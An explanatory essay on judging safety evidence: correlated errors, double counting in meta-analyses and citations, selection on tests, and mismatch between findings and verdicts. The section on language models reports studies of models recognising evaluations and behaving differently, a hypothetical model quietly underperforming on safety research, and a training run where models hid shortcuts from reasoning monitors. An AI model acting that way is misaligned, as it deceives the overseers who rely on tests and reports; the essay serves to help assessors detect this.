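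Voting still improved reliability in the experiment. Groups of three programs failed on about 40 cases per million, compared with 700 for the average single program. But if the programs had failed independently, the groups would have failed on only about 1 per million, so an engineer who assumed independence would have claimed a system some 40 times as reliable as the real one. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability expected of life-critical software. The arguments for assuming it without experimental evidence aren't strong enough either.

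### Neglecting the correlation

People often overlook dependence even when they know its exact source. In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (2019), the economists Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann paid participants to estimate an unknown number from several computer-generated signals. Some participants saw each signal separately. Others saw one signal and a set of reports, each of which averaged that signal with a different new one. The experimenters explained the averaging, so these participants could work out the original signals.

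Suppose the four signals are 40, 10, 20 and 10, which average 20. The participant sees 40 and then three mixed reports of 25, 30 and 25, each the average of the first signal and one of the others. A participant who averages the four numbers they see gets 30, because the first signal has 62.5% of the weight when it should have 25%.

Many participants did roughly this, while others corrected for the overlap fully or nearly so. Most of those who got it wrong could do the arithmetic but had trouble noticing the problem and thinking it through when the set-up was moderately complicated. Their estimates improved a great deal when the experimenters drew their attention to the underlying signals. A safety committee has a harder task because it has no diagram of where its reports came from. But asking what each report relied on before discussing how many agree takes little effort and addresses the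 step that participants missed.

### Language models that make the same mistakes

AI companies increasingly use AI models to review code, grade tests and check the work of other models. Cheap AI-written code has also revived N-version programming, according to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026). In both cases it matters whether different models make different mistakes.

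*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examines questions that two models both answered wrongly. On one set of multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each, pairs drawn from 71 models chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a second set, with 349 models and usually more options, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company or with the same basic design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after allowing for company and design.

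A model that grades another model's answers without an answer key marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that such graders inflated the scores of models less accurate than themselves, especially models from their own company.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, reached similar results with a measure that adjusts for how often two accurate models agree because both are right. They compared 130 models with others of similar accuracy from different developers and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Harder questions didn't explain much of the trend. They also found that models used as judges favoured models similar to themselves. One judge from Alibaba's Qwen family rated a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model from Meta 67% correct,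 but when the researchers checked both against the right answers, the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

Some of this agreement may come from the questions. A badly worded question or a tempting wrong option can mislead people too, so a shared mistake on such a question is weak evidence of shared training. Whatever their cause, shared mistakes make counting votes less reliable for an assessor. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

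Kohli calculated the effective number for a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli checked their answers against the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between errors was 0.39, so the nine models were equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Adding similar models could not raise this number above about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, but an assessor who assumed their errors were independent would have expected about 99.99%.

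Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which the 100 people disagreed, so some of the nine models' "errors" may be reasonable readings, which would make the true dependence smaller. But the effective number stayed between 2.0 and 2.5 on other tasks, including one where the panel was right 93% of the time.

Using leading models from different companies doesn't seem to make their errors much more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.42 between the errors of leading models from different providers, about the same as the 0.40 between two versions of Google's Gemini. Six leading models were equivalent to 1.88 independent judges. Adding five weaker open-weight models raised this to 3.83, because the two groups made different mistakes. But the larger panel didn't always vote more accurately, because the weaker models were wrong more often.

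The correlations can be even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared three models' predictions on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, which makes the three equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. It cites typical correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. The human figures come from earlier research on other questions, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large. At a correlation of 0.2, even two people would count as more independent forecasters than the three models do.

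### Models that recognise tests

A language model can also spoil many tests at once if it can tell that they are tests. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, 2025) gave models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave a random test transcript a higher probability of being a test than a random real one 83% of the time. Guessing would give 50%, and the human baseline was 92%. Models have become far more capable since then.

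Recognising a test undermines the result only if it changes how the model behaves. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues found signs of such a change in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025). They trained OpenAI's o3 model not to take covert actions, such as secretly breaking rules or withholding information, and the rate of such actions in tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the model's written reasoning often mentioned that it might be in a test. When the researchers experimentally varied this awareness, covert actions became rarer as it increased and more common as it decreased. They could not rule out that better recognition of tests caused part of the improvement.

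The blind-spot calculation also applies when a model can recognise tests. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is unsafe and, if it is, a 20% chance that it recognises every test the developer can devise and behaves well throughout. Even after thousands of clean tests, the chance that the model is unsafe is still about 1%. This holds even if different teams test for cyberattacks, deception and sabotage, because the model could recognise all of their tests.

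A model's imperfect ability to recognise tests does much less damage to an evaluation if its mistakes vary from test to test. If an unsafe model fails to recognise one test in ten, roughly at random, then about ten in every hundred tests will catch it unaware. But if it recognises tests by something they all have in common, such as invented company names or unusually tidy files, it may recognise every one. It could also behave well whenever it is unsure, and then even the tests it doesn't recognise would reveal little. Making tests more realistic addresses this problem directly, which running more of them does not. Records of how the model behaves in real use are also valuable because they don't depend on convincing it that a test is real. An outside review, such as those by the evaluation organisation METR, adds most when the reviewers don't rely on the developer's own tests.

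Models now help produce safety evidence about models. Suppose a model did worse work on safety research than on other tasks and didn't disclose it. If a developer used that model to write the tests, grade the answers and check the grading code, this one fault could weaken all three.

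## Counting the same evidence twice

Double counting means entering one observation into an assessment two or more times, so that there appears to be more evidence than there is. This is a different error from relying on five tests that share a simulator. Those tests may all miss the same fault, but each is a separate observation that could have come out differently.

Suppose the hospital committee gets a fifth report on the infusion pump, in which a consultant concludes that the pump doses accurately. If the consultant ran 500 new tests with the same salt water the engineers used, the two reports are dependent, but the committee does have 500 more tests. If the consultant only read the engineers' report and agreed with it, the committee has no new tests and gains, at most, some reassurance that the engineers analysed their original 2,000 tests correctly.

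To correct for dependence, an analyst has to estimate how strongly the errors are linked. A pure duplicate only needs to be deleted, but it is hard to notice because the second copy may have a different author, title and number of patients.

### Trials entered twice

Senn (2009), in *Overstating the evidence*, found several kinds of duplication in leading medical journals, some in work by acknowledged experts. One meta-analysis in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* assessed the safety of anticholinergics, a class of drugs for chronic lung disease. The reviewers included a pooled analysis of two studies and also entered one of those studies separately.

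In the two-hospital example from the first section, the pooled estimate was 2.4 fewer dosing errors per 1,000 infusions, with a standard error of 0.89. If an analyst enters Hospital A's result (4 fewer) twice, the estimate rises to 2.7 and the calculated standard error falls to 0.82, making the estimate look more precise. The true standard error rises to 0.94, because the new estimate gives too much weight to the less precise hospital.

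The same review of lung drugs included both a preliminary report of short-term results and the full report of the same trial, so it counted the short-term data twice. In a safety review, this can hide harm that takes time to appear. If a trial follows 1,000 patients for a year and records 5 injuries in the first three months and 35 in the other nine, the rate is 40 injuries per 1,000 patient-years. Adding the three-month report as a separate study gives 45 injuries in 1,250 patient-years, or 36 per 1,000, because the safer early months are counted twice.

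Senn gives a less obvious example with rats. Researchers studying whether by-products of water treatment cause low birthweight combined five studies of people with eight of animals. For the animal studies, they wrongly treated the pups in a litter as independent observations rather than as repeated measurements on one mother. Suppose an experiment has 10 litters of 12 pups, and birthweights within a litter have a correlation of 0.5. The 120 pups are then worth about 18 independent ones, by the effective-number formula from the previous section. An analyst who counts all 120 understates the standard error by a factor of about 2.5. This case is close to ordinary dependence because the pups are different animals, but the analysis counts each mother 12 times.

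A simple check can expose some impossible claims of precision. Many medical studies report an odds ratio, which compares the odds of a disease in exposed and unexposed people. The variance of its logarithm is roughly the sum of one over the number of people in each of four groups: exposed and ill, exposed and well, unexposed and ill, unexposed and well. That sum is smallest when all four groups are the same size, which gives:

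$$V \ge \frac{16}{N}$$

$V$ is the variance and $N$ is the total number of people. A study with a reported standard error of 0.1, and so a variance of 0.01, must have at least 1,600 people. Peter Lee applied limits of this kind to a meta-analysis of passive smoking in the *BMJ* and found at least one study with too few people for its reported precision.

Lee was a consultant to the tobacco industry, and Senn had advised the maker of tiotropium, a drug covered by one of the meta-analyses he criticised. Senn thinks such ties stop mattering once the dispute is about whether a standard error is too small, since anyone can check. He did not estimate how common these errors are, saying only that examples weren't hard to find. He noted that a popular ten-point checklist for judging reviews had six points about finding and selecting studies and none that explicitly mentioned double counting. Trying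 to include every relevant study, as such a checklist encourages, makes it easier to count the same evidence twice.

### One control group in two comparisons

Another of Senn's cases is a meta-analysis of short and long courses of antibiotics for ear infections. It listed one trial twice, once with 375 patients and once with 386. The trial had three groups: 178 patients on one long course, 189 on another, and 197 on a short course. The reviewers had apparently compared each long course with the same short-course group, since 178 + 197 is 375 and 189 + 197 is 386. The two entries add up to 761 patients, but only 564 took part. Senn thought the reviewers had done this at least three times.

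With groups of equal size, the effect on the standard error is easy to work out. Call the average results in the two treatment groups $A$ and $B$ and the average in the control group $C$, and let each have variance $v$. The two comparisons are $A - C$ and $B - C$. Each has variance $2v$. If patients in the control group happen to do unusually badly, both treatments look better than they are, so the comparisons have a covariance of $v$, the variance of $C$. Their correlation is therefore:

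$$\frac{v}{\sqrt{2v \times 2v}} = 0.5$$

An analyst who takes them for independent trials gives their average a variance of $2v/2 = v$. But the average is really $(A + B)/2 - C$, and its variance is:

$$\frac{v}{2} + v = 1.5v$$

The true standard error is $\sqrt{1.5}$, or about 1.22, times the calculated one, so a calculated 95% interval will contain the true value only about 89% of the time. In the antibiotic trial, the groups differ slightly in size, and the correlation is about 0.48 if results vary equally within each group.

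The error grows with the number of treatment groups. With five treatments compared to one control group, the true standard error is about 1.73 times the calculated one. But a trial with a shared control group is usually only one of many in a meta-analysis, so the standard error of the overall result is understated by a smaller factor.

### Correcting for overlap

The simplest remedy is to merge the treatment groups. Reviewers of the antibiotic trial could have combined the patients on the two long courses into one group of 367 and compared it once with the 197 on the short course. They would have needed only the results and the number of patients in each group. Merging makes sense if the question is whether long courses work better than short ones, but it hides any difference between the two long courses.

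A multivariate model keeps both comparisons and includes the covariance between them. If the comparisons share a control group, the analyst can calculate the covariance from the variance of that group's result, and trial reports usually include enough data to do this. If the studies have overlapping populations, the analyst would need to know how many people are in both, and reports seldom give that number.

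Ahn, McClure and colleagues faced this problem when they combined studies of cancer in firefighters (*Methodological and Practical Challenges in Synthesizing Occupational Cancer Studies*, 2024). One study of cancer deaths in California used data from 1988 to 2003 and another used data from 1988 to 2007, so many of the same people were probably in both. If every case in the shorter study is also in the longer one, and both studies measure the same thing, the shorter study adds nothing and the analyst should leave it out. Partial overlap is harder to handle. Two Nordic studies covered 1961 to 2005 and 1968 to 2014, so dropping either would lose information.

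Robust variance estimation is useful when the analyst knows which results may share data but not how much. It works out the standard error from how far the results actually fall from the pooled estimate. In its basic form:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{\sum_g \left( \sum_{i \in g} w_i e_i \right)^2}{\left( \sum_i w_i \right)^2}$$

Here $w_i$ is the weight of result $i$, $e_i$ is its distance from the pooled estimate, and each $g$ is a group of results that may overlap, such as all the studies from California. The formula adds the deviations within a group before squaring them. Two results with a weight of 1 that both lie 2 above the pooled estimate contribute 4 + 4 = 8 to the top of the fraction if they are in separate groups, but (2 + 2)² = 16 if they are in the same group. The interval therefore widens, as it should, when results in a group deviate in the same direction.

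Analysts still have to guess the correlation within groups, as Ahn and colleagues point out. In robust variance estimation, a bad guess mostly makes the weights inefficient and has little effect on the standard error. The method depends more on having a fair number of groups that are independent of each other. If the same patients appear in two papers and the analyst doesn't know it, the papers go into different groups and the method doesn't protect against counting those patients twice.

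The practical harm from overlap is less clear than the algebra. Ahn and colleagues simulated meta-analyses in which 15% to 60% of the studies overlapped and found almost no bias in the pooled estimate. They describe the standard errors as too large in some places and too small in others, so their simulation doesn't establish how overlap affects precision.

To find genes that predict whether a cancer drug will work, laboratories measure gene activity and drug response in the same standard lines of cancer cells. Many data sets have gaps, which researchers often fill with measurements from another laboratory's study. When the two studies then agree about a gene, they agree partly because they share some of the same measurements. *The impact of violating the independence assumption in meta-analysis on biomarker discovery* (Abbas-Aghababazadeh, Xu and Haibe-Kains, 2023) reports simulations in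 which adding more non-independent results made the pooled estimates less accurate, and their intervals contained the true value less often. Treating dependent studies as independent also produced more false discoveries.

### Reviews of the same studies

Decision makers often read several systematic reviews of one question, and researchers now write "overviews" that combine them. Three reviews that reach the same conclusion may have pooled the same ten trials, so their agreement can look like stronger support than it is.

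Pieper, Antoine and colleagues (2014), in *Systematic review finds overlapping reviews were not mentioned in every other overview*, introduced a measure of this overlap called the corrected covered area. To calculate it, draw a table with a row for each original study and a column for each review, and put a tick wherever a review includes a study. Then:

$$\text{CCA} = \frac{N - r}{rc - r}$$

- $N$ is the total number of ticks.
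- $r$ is the number of rows, meaning different original studies.
- $c$ is the number of columns, meaning reviews.

Each study's first tick puts it in the table, so the remaining $N - r$ ticks are repeats. If every review included every study, there would be $rc$ ticks, of which $rc - r$ would be repeats. The measure is therefore the share of possible repeats that occur. It runs from 0%, when no study appears in more than one review, to 100%, when all the reviews include exactly the same studies.

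In an example from Pieper and colleagues, four reviews include 12 different studies a total of 22 times. The corrected covered area, which measures the overlap between reviews, is (22 − 12) / (4 × 12 − 12) = 10/36, or 28%. They call overlap slight up to 5%, moderate from 6% to 10%, high from 11% to 15%, and very high above 15%.

They applied the measure to 60 overviews from 2009 to 2011. Only 32 mentioned overlap, and six of those raised the problem without looking into it. The median overlap score was 4%, which counts as slight. But in the median overview, a quarter of the original studies appeared in more than one review, so an overview with a "slight" score can still include repeats.

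The labels can mislead for another reason. Rearranging the formula gives the average number of reviews in which each study appears:

$$\frac{N}{r} = 1 + \text{CCA} \times (c - 1)$$

*Role of probiotic supplementation in preventing ventilator-associated pneumonia among critically ill patients*, an overview of at least 16 meta-analyses, has a corrected covered area of 12.1%, which means the average study appears in at least 2.8 of the meta-analyses. If the overview covered only two meta-analyses, the same 12.1% would mean the average study appeared in 1.1 of them.

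A single score can also hide complete duplication. Pieper and colleagues imagine three reviews that each include the same five studies, and a fourth that includes 50 others. The score is 6.1%, which counts as moderate, although three of the four reviews contain identical evidence. If the fourth review had 1,000 studies, the score would be 0.3%. Scoring each pair of reviews separately would reveal the duplication, since three of the pairs would score 100%.

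The measure counts publications, not patients, so a trial of 20 people affects it as much as a trial of 20,000. It also treats the preliminary report that Senn found alongside the full one as a separate study, because each publication gets its own row. The measure is useful for warning assessors that reviews overlap, but they can't use it to work out how much to widen an interval.

### Citations that multiply a few data sets

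People also count the same evidence twice when they judge it informally. A claim that appears in dozens of papers seems well established, even if the papers all cite the same few experiments.

In *How citation distortions create unfounded authority*, Greenberg (2009) traced one such claim through the medical literature. Beta amyloid is a protein known for its part in Alzheimer's disease. Many researchers believed that in patients with a muscle disease called inclusion body myositis, muscle fibres also produce beta amyloid and are injured by it. Greenberg searched PubMed for every English-language paper that discussed whether beta amyloid or its precursors were abnormally present in these patients' muscle fibres. He found 242 papers with 675 citations between them, and noted whether each citation supported the claim.

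A standard method for finding the most influential points in a network picked out ten papers, all supporting the claim. Only four contained experimental data on it. All four came from one laboratory, and two probably reported mostly the same data without citing each other. So the ten most influential papers together contained perhaps three separate data sets on the claim.

Six other papers had data that contradicted or weakened the claim. In three of them, independent laboratories examined a total of 35 patients and found no affected muscle fibres in 28 and five or fewer in each of the other seven. A typical sample contains thousands of fibres. Yet the four supportive papers received 94% of the 214 citations to these ten papers. The laboratory that wrote the supportive papers also wrote two of the critical ones, which suggests that other researchers were passing over the critical papers because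 of their results rather than who wrote them.

Much of the apparent support came from papers with no data of their own. Greenberg counted 220,553 supportive "citation paths", or chains leading from one paper to the next, and 95% of them ran through four review articles by one research group. He calls this growth in support through papers without data "amplification". Some papers also cited guesses as facts. One paper had suggested that deposits of the protein "may represent early changes" in the disease, and a later paper cited it for the unqualified claim that the deposits come before other damage.

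The claim could still be true, even though it was badly cited. Greenberg also studied just one belief, chosen partly because so many papers had stated it, so his results can't show how often this happens. But other researchers have found similar patterns. *Pulmonary Metastasectomy for Colorectal Cancer*, which covers surgery to remove bowel cancer that has spread to the lungs, reports that the surgeons who wrote follow-up studies had cited each other heavily, while a paper questioning whether the operation worked received two citations. *Selective citation in the literature on swimming in chlorinated water* reports that in research on chlorinated pools and childhood asthma, five of the six most-cited researchers worked in the same group, and one study appeared in two publications.

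An assessor can guard against double counting by tracing each citation back to the original experiment and counting data sets instead of papers. This is slow work, but often most of the citations lead back to the same few data sets.

### Judging a system by the measure that shaped it

Developers can double count a single test if they use it to build or choose a system and then again to judge that system.

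Imagine a company that trains 20 versions of a piece of software, each of which would safely answer 90% of the questions users might ask. The company tests every version on the same 100 questions and picks the one with the highest score. The scores differ only by chance, and the highest will be about 95 on average. The company then reports that its software is 95% safe. On 100 new questions, the chosen version would average 90, because the luck that got it chosen wouldn't carry over. If the versions really differed in safety, part of the winner's lead would be real, but its original score would still tend to be too high.

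The usual remedy is to hold back a second test and use it only for the final judgment. This works until the developers start responding to the second test too. Suppose a safe system passes it 95% of the time and an unsafe one 30% of the time. If the system is tested once, a pass has a likelihood ratio of about 3. Now suppose that after each failure the developers make changes that don't affect safety and try again, up to six attempts in total. If the attempts are independent, an unsafe system eventually passes 88% of the time and a safe one almost always does, so the likelihood ratio of the eventual pass is about 1.1. A committee that sees only the pass can't tell whether it came from one attempt or several, so it needs to know how many attempts there were and what changed between them.

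Training on a measure goes further than picking a version that scored well by chance, because it changes the system until the measure improves. The system may become safer, or it may change only in the respect that the developers measured.

*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally acted on the model's written reasoning. Over the run, open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report on the model. The run was small and not part of any production model. Signs of shortcuts in the solutions themselves rose by 26%. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the written reasoning, discussion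 of shortcuts stayed roughly constant.

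## Findings narrower than the verdict

The finding that open discussion of shortcuts fell in Google's training run was correct. It would mislead only a reader who concluded that the model also took fewer shortcuts.

A scope mismatch is a difference between the scope of a finding and the scope of the verdict that rests on it. It can occur along five dimensions, and the hospital committee's case for its infusion pump has a mismatch on every one:

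| Dimension | What the findings cover | What the verdict covers |
|---|---|---|
| System or version | Version 3.1 of the dose code | Pumps that now ship with version 3.2 |
| Population | 400 adults on one ward | All patients, including children |
| Conditions of use | Salt water on a bench | Thick drugs, low batteries, tired nurses |
| Outcome | Doses within 5% of the setting | Harm to patients |
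| Period | One month | The years the hospital will keep the pump |

Every useful verdict goes beyond its findings somewhere. The committee cares about next year's patients, and no study has included them. Going beyond the findings is a mistake only when the verdict is given the same confidence as the finding, with no reason to think the result would hold in the wider scope. Like other doubt about assumptions, doubt about whether the result would hold there doesn't shrink when someone repeats the original test.

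### Indirectness in medicine

In GRADE, this problem is called indirectness, and it is one of the five reasons for rating evidence down. *Core GRADE 5* (Guyatt, Iorio and colleagues, 2025) tells reviewers to compare their question with the studies as carried out, which may differ from what was planned. For instance, investigators who wanted a long follow-up may have run out of money.

A difference alone doesn't lower the rating. Reviewers ask how likely it is that the size of the effect differs substantially because of it, and the usual answer depends on the kind of difference:

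- Population: usually unlikely. Relative effects tend to be similar in men and women, or in older and younger patients.
- Intervention: sometimes likely, for example when many patients in a trial stopped taking the drug.
- Comparison: often likely when investigators tested a new drug against a placebo or an inferior treatment, although a better one existed. In 7 of 49 American trials in multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, investigators began enrolling patients after another trial had already shown that the control group's treatment was inferior.
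- Outcome: very likely when the trial measured a surrogate, meaning a stand-in for what patients care about, such as bone density for fractures.

When reviewers take off two levels instead of one, it is mostly for surrogates that are a long way from the outcome of interest.

Population differences can still matter a great deal. Trials in 2020 and 2021 showed that certain antibody drugs reduced deaths from covid-19, and the World Health Organization recommended them. Then the omicron variants spread, and laboratory tests showed that the drugs neutralised these variants much less well. Nobody had run a trial against the new variants. The old trials were still sound, but the guideline panel decided that they had become very indirect evidence for patients with omicron and recommended strongly against the drugs.

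Whether a trial's evidence is indirect also depends on who is using it. In a trial of over 84,000 people in Norway, Poland and Sweden, investigators invited some to have a colonoscopy, and between a third and just over 60% of those invited had one, depending on the country. The invitation cut the risk of bowel cancer by 18%, or about 2 cases per 1,000 people over ten years. This is direct evidence for a health minister deciding whether to send invitations, but indirect evidence for a person deciding whether to accept one, who needs to know the effect of the colonoscopy itself. An analysis of the Norwegian participants estimated that having a colonoscopy cut the risk by 45%, or about 6 cases per 1,000, but this estimate has a greater risk of bias because people who accept an invitation may differ from those who ignore it.

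Indirect evidence is sometimes the best available. Patients with mechanical heart valves need long-term blood thinners, but studies of such patients on dialysis gave only very uncertain evidence about bleeding. Reviewers turned to five randomized trials of the blood thinner warfarin in other patients, where it roughly tripled the rate of bleeding. They still had moderate certainty after lowering the rating for indirectness. Guyatt and colleagues think a drug's harms carry over from one illness to another more reliably than its benefits do.

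GRADE leaves the central judgment to the reviewers. If all the evidence comes from younger people, there are no data to show whether older people respond differently, so reviewers have to reason from biology or from similar diseases. Guyatt and colleagues accept that this is less secure. Two panels could lower the rating by different numbers of levels for the same mismatch, and a level doesn't correspond to any set amount of doubt. Some reviewers have tried using explicit numbers to model how an effect on a surrogate would translate into an effect on patients, but Guyatt and colleagues left this out of their method because they expected little gain from it.

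New versions of a device raise the same problem. Glucose monitors for diabetes change so quickly that much of the evidence is about older systems. Guideline writers have alternated between excluding those studies and including them at a lower rating.

### Drugs that fixed the heartbeat

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. The drugs encainide and flecainide suppress those beats, which gave reason to hope that they would also prevent sudden deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether they did.

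Of the first 2,309 patients to try a drug, the investigators randomized the 1,727 whose extra heartbeats it suppressed. So the treatment had already succeeded on the surrogate outcome in everyone who entered the main comparison. *Preliminary report* (1989) found that over an average of ten months, 56 of 730 patients on encainide or flecainide died (7.7%), compared with 22 of 725 on placebo (3.0%). Non-fatal cardiac arrests and deaths from irregular heartbeats, which the drugs should have prevented, totaled 33 on the drugs and 9 on placebo. The investigators stopped that part of the trial.

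The argument for the drugs had two true premises. The drugs suppress extra beats, and patients with more extra beats die more often. But the argument also depended on two premises that nobody had established. The first was that suppressing the beats lowers the risk of death, which wouldn't follow if a damaged heart causes both the beats and the deaths. The second was that the drugs have no other effect on the heart that kills more people than they save. More studies of extra beats could not have tested either of these premises.

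Less serious outcomes would not have revealed the danger, because fainting, heart failure and further nonfatal heart attacks were about equally common in the two groups. When the investigators later examined the deaths in detail, they still couldn't explain how the drugs had caused them.

CAST has a limited scope too, and its investigators wrote that they didn't know whether the results applied to other patients. According to *Flecainide in Structural Heart Disease*, doctors extended the results too far, to people with thickened heart muscle or stable coronary disease, without direct data on either group. For those patients, CAST is indirect evidence of harm, which is a good reason for caution but can't establish whether there is a danger or how large it is.

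### A rocket on a new flight path

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course little more than 30 seconds after lift-off, broke up and exploded. It tracked its movements with two identical units that ran almost the same software as those on its predecessor, Ariane 4.

One routine in that software aligned the unit before launch. It kept running for about 40 seconds after lift-off so that Ariane 4 engineers could restart the countdown quickly after a last-moment halt. Ariane 5 didn't need this, but the engineers saw no reason to change software that worked. The routine calculated a number that rose with the rocket's horizontal speed and converted it to a 16-bit integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 4's path, the number never reached that limit. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast, and the conversion failed. The software then shut the unit down, as its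 specification required. The backup unit had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The main computer read the failed unit's error data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go.

The account in the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) includes several occasions when engineers could have noticed the mismatch:

- They identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four. They left three unprotected to limit the computer's workload, having reasoned that these were physically limited or had a large safety margin. For the variable that failed, this was true on Ariane 4's path.
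- The companies and agencies involved agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification. The supplier tested the unit against harsher physical conditions than Ariane 5 would produce, but never against its flight path.
- In simulations of the whole flight, engineers replaced the units with software models, partly because they considered the real ones fully qualified already.

The Board concluded that a ground test with simulated Ariane 5 signals would have exposed the fault. Simulations after the accident reproduced it.

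Ariane 4's record was good evidence that the software worked on Ariane 4. It had a likelihood ratio of 1 as evidence about this fault, because the flights would have gone equally well with or without the fault, however many there were. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board wanted a statement of operating limits for every mission-critical device. If someone had written down the highest horizontal speed the software could handle, a colleague could have compared it with Ariane 5's trajectory in minutes.

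### Worse than one comparator, or worse than each?

Sometimes the verdict does not follow logically from the findings. Merck withdrew the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, in September 2004, after a placebo-controlled trial linked long-term use to cardiovascular disease. Weeks later, Jüni, Nartey and colleagues (2004), in *Risk of cardiovascular events and rofecoxib*, argued that it should have been withdrawn several years earlier. They had pooled trials that compared rofecoxib with placebo, with the painkiller naproxen, or with other painkillers of the same family. In the pooled data up to the end of 2000, patients on rofecoxib had 2.3 times the risk of a heart attack of patients in the comparison groups (95% interval 1.2 to 4.3).

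Senn objected to the conclusion drawn from the pooled analysis, not to pooling different comparators. The analysis tests whether rofecoxib carries the same risk as all the comparators. If the data rule that out, rofecoxib differs from at least one of them, but Jüni and colleagues implied that it differed from each, including placebo. The distinction matters because investigators in the largest trial had attributed their result to naproxen protecting the heart. If they were right, rofecoxib could carry more risk than naproxen but no more than placebo.

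The separate results, with one more year of data, look like this:

| Comparator | Relative risk of heart attack | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Placebo | 1.04 | 0.34 to 3.12 |
| Painkillers other than naproxen | 1.55 | 0.55 to 4.36 |
| Naproxen | 2.93 | 1.36 to 6.33 |
| All together | 2.24 | 1.24 to 4.02 |

Jüni and colleagues had two reasons for treating the comparators alike. The three results did not differ significantly (p = 0.41), and in the 11 observational studies they pooled, naproxen reduced the risk of a heart attack by only 14%. If rofecoxib were harmless, that much protection would make it look about 1.16 times as risky as naproxen (1 divided by 0.86), but the largest trial had found a five-fold difference.

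Senn answered that failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. The test had only 64 heart attacks, and the placebo result is compatible with anything from a third of the risk to three times the risk. He also thought it was the wrong kind of test. Analysts often assume that one treatment has a similar effect in different groups of patients until the data show otherwise. Here the assumption was that two different treatments, naproxen and placebo, have the same effect on the heart, which is the sort of question the trials were meant to answer. A company could easily abuse this reasoning. If it had a lot of data showing that drug A is better than drug C, and one small trial that found no significant difference between A and B, it could pool A with B and announce that B is better than C, even though very few patients had taken B.

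Senn's alternative was to combine the comparison between rofecoxib and naproxen with evidence on naproxen and placebo. Multiplying the two relative risks (2.93 × 0.86) gives a rough estimate of 2.5 for rofecoxib against placebo, with an interval from about 1.2 to 5.5. So the data could support the claim that rofecoxib was worse than placebo, but only when combined with the observational studies. Those studies disagreed, largely according to whether Merck had paid for them.

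The claim about placebo turned out to be true. In *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib* (2008), the final analysis of the trial that led to the withdrawal, 59 people on rofecoxib had a heart attack or stroke or died from certain causes, compared with 34 on placebo. But the placebo-controlled trials that Merck had completed by December 2000, including unpublished ones, were alarming but inconclusive. Their combined rate of deaths and clot-related events was 2.18 times as high on rofecoxib, with an interval from 0.93 to 5.81. Senn didn't think this excused Merck. From 2000, it was clear that patients who chose rofecoxib over naproxen were accepting a risk to the heart in exchange for a benefit to the stomach, and he thought they should have been told, whatever the explanation.

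The trials also had a population mismatch. Their comparison groups typically had 1.45 heart attacks per 1,000 patient-years. Among middle-aged and older people in Tennessee's Medicaid programme, where many rofecoxib users already had heart disease, the rate was 11.6. If rofecoxib multiplies both rates by 2.24, it causes one extra heart attack a year for every 556 patients like those in the trials, and one for every 70 in Tennessee. An assessor who used the trial rate for the Tennessee patients would therefore underestimate the number harmed by a factor of eight, even if the relative risk were the same in both populations.

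### Why an average looks more certain than it should

Pooling makes scope mismatches easier to miss because the pooled result is an average over many settings, while a verdict is often about one.

Suppose 25 hospitals each measure how many dosing errors the new pump prevents per 100 infusions. Each estimate has a standard error $s$ of 0.1. The true benefit also differs between hospitals, with a standard deviation $\tau$ of 0.2. The 95% confidence interval for the average benefit extends on either side by:

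$$1.96 \sqrt{\frac{s^2 + \tau^2}{k}} = 1.96 \sqrt{\frac{0.01 + 0.04}{25}} \approx 0.09$$

Here $k$ is the number of hospitals. Now suppose a 26th hospital wants to know what it can expect. Its own true benefit will differ from the average, and it doesn't know the average exactly either. The prediction interval, which is meant to contain the true effect in a new setting, allows for both:

$$1.96 \sqrt{\tau^2 + \frac{s^2 + \tau^2}{k}} = 1.96 \sqrt{0.04 + 0.002} \approx 0.40$$

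In the first formula, everything is divided by the number of hospitals. In the second, $\tau^2$ stands by itself, so more hospitals can't remove it:

| Number of hospitals | Confidence interval for the average | Prediction interval for a new hospital |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | ± 0.20 | ± 0.44 |
| 25 | ± 0.09 | ± 0.40 |
| 100 | ± 0.04 | ± 0.39 |
| 1,000 | ± 0.01 | ± 0.39 |

If a pump reduces errors by an average of 0.3 across 25 hospitals, with a confidence interval of 0.21 to 0.39, it looks like a safe purchase. The prediction interval for a new hospital is wider, running from 0.70 fewer errors to 0.10 more, and there is about a 7% chance that the pump would increase errors there.

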